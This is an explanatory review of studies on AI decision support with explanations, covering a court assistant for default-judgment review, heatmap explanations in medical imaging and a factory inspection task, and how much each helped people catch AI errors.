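A default judgment is a ruling that a court can make against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, although a file averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to build an assistant for this work.

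For each legal requirement, the assistant finds relevant pages and copies out quotations or tables. A program discards any that don't appear in the file. The assistant then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites the remaining evidence. For example, it might cite the sentence in the complaint that gives the date of the debtor's last payment. The reviewer can open the page with that sentence highlighted.

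The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Across seven requirements, the students were right on average 88.4% of the time alone and 93.7% with the assistant, and they reviewed each requirement about 26% faster with it. The assistant by itself was right 92.7% of the time, and the small lead that students using it had over it was not statistically significant.

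Every recommendation came with reasons and quoted evidence, and the comparison group had no AI, so we can't tell from the experiment what the quotations contributed. A bare "satisfied" or "not satisfied" from an AI that is right 93% of the time might have improved accuracy just as much.

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unaided students tended to do slightly better on the same cases. Students found 75 of the 89 defects with the assistant and 67 without it. Six of the eight extra defects concerned the same requirement, that the plaintiff not request more than the original complaint did. Across all 1,428 decisions, the assistant prevented about 76 errors, so most of its benefit came from students wrongly rejecting valid requirements less often.

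The students were also new to the task. Court staff may have handled hundreds of these cases, but they have less time for each, so the assistant could help them more or less than it helped the students.

### How often do researchers test the AI's mistakes?

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI advice on medical images. Thirty-three had ten or fewer clinicians. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, both using explanations designed for that purpose. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the studies that found harm deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong, and clinicians still followed its advice 86% of the time.

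The review reports better results for decisions in general, with benefits in 23 of the 34 studies that measured them. But some of those benefits came from the AI rather than its explanations. In one example, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that was not significant.

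*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the AI more would have looked like an improvement.

Ud Din and colleagues found only one study of AI advice with explanations during live clinical work. In that study, 45 emergency department physicians received an AI's predictions with heatmaps while treating patients. The AI was highly accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Experiments that require people to consider the AI's advice may therefore overstate its influence, whether helpful or harmful.

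### Why did heatmaps help most in the factory?

Explanations might help professionals more the further the AI outperforms them, since they then gain more by following its advice. The next table compares the AI's lead with the gain from explanations in the four experiments that report both as balanced accuracy. The lead is the AI's balanced accuracy minus that of people who saw its advice without an explanation.

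| | AI's lead | Gain from explanations | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 7.0 points | 7.7 points | +10.5 points |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 3.1 points | 4.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Dermatologists, 2024 | about 9 points | 0.9 points | −4.8 points |
| Dermatologists, 2025 | about 7 points | 2.8 points | Not reported |

The dermatologists in 2024 gained the least, although they had the most to gain by deferring to the AI. The AI's lead therefore clearly doesn't predict the benefit on its own, even though the leads in the last two rows are approximate because their AI's accuracy was measured on a larger set of images. The lead matters more in determining whether extra deference does harm. If doctors responded to the AI as the radiologists did, heatmaps would improve ordinary accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 42% of the time,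 even though they made the radiologists more likely to follow its mistakes.

The results fit better with a difference in how easily people can check the explanations. A heatmap of a circuit board points to a spot that the worker can compare with the reference picture to see whether a component is missing. On a chest X-ray, the heatmap points to a shadow, and the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Dermatologists disagree about the features that their AI names. Jabbour's heatmaps showed that the model was using the wrong evidence, but not what illness the patient had.

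The court experiment is consistent with this. The assistant significantly improved accuracy on three requirements, all of which involve searching many pages for a particular fact, such as an address or a date. Once the assistant has found the relevant sentence, a person can check it in seconds. The improvement was not significant on the requirement that involves the most reasoning, tracing who has owned the debt.

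It is easy to call an explanation checkable after learning that it worked, as with Fok and Weld's table of earlier results. The factory differed from the clinics in other ways too. For example, its AI was right on 97.5% of the boards. A better test would use the same workers and AI to compare defects that anyone can see with defects that take judgement to recognise.

The evidence that expertise matters is weaker. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowdworkers, and heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. The uncertainty in the second figure is larger than the difference. The more clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study used the skin microscope, the more they gained from explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2). The follow-up found no such relationship (−0.08), though it measured experience in years of practice,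 which may be a poor measure of skill at the task. Neither study tested whether people could interpret the explanations.

These comparisons are about skill, but professionals may also have private knowledge of a case. Most of the experiments removed that knowledge by giving the person and the AI the same picture or file. The dermatologists, for instance, had no patient history. Jabbour's clinicians did have symptoms and laboratory results as well as the X-ray, and with the ordinary model, those who saw explanations gained only 1.5 points more than those who didn't. But the explanations were heatmaps, which give a doctor little to connect with a blood test. An explanation that named the sign the AI had found might be more useful to a doctor who knows, say, that an old injury left a scar in the same place.
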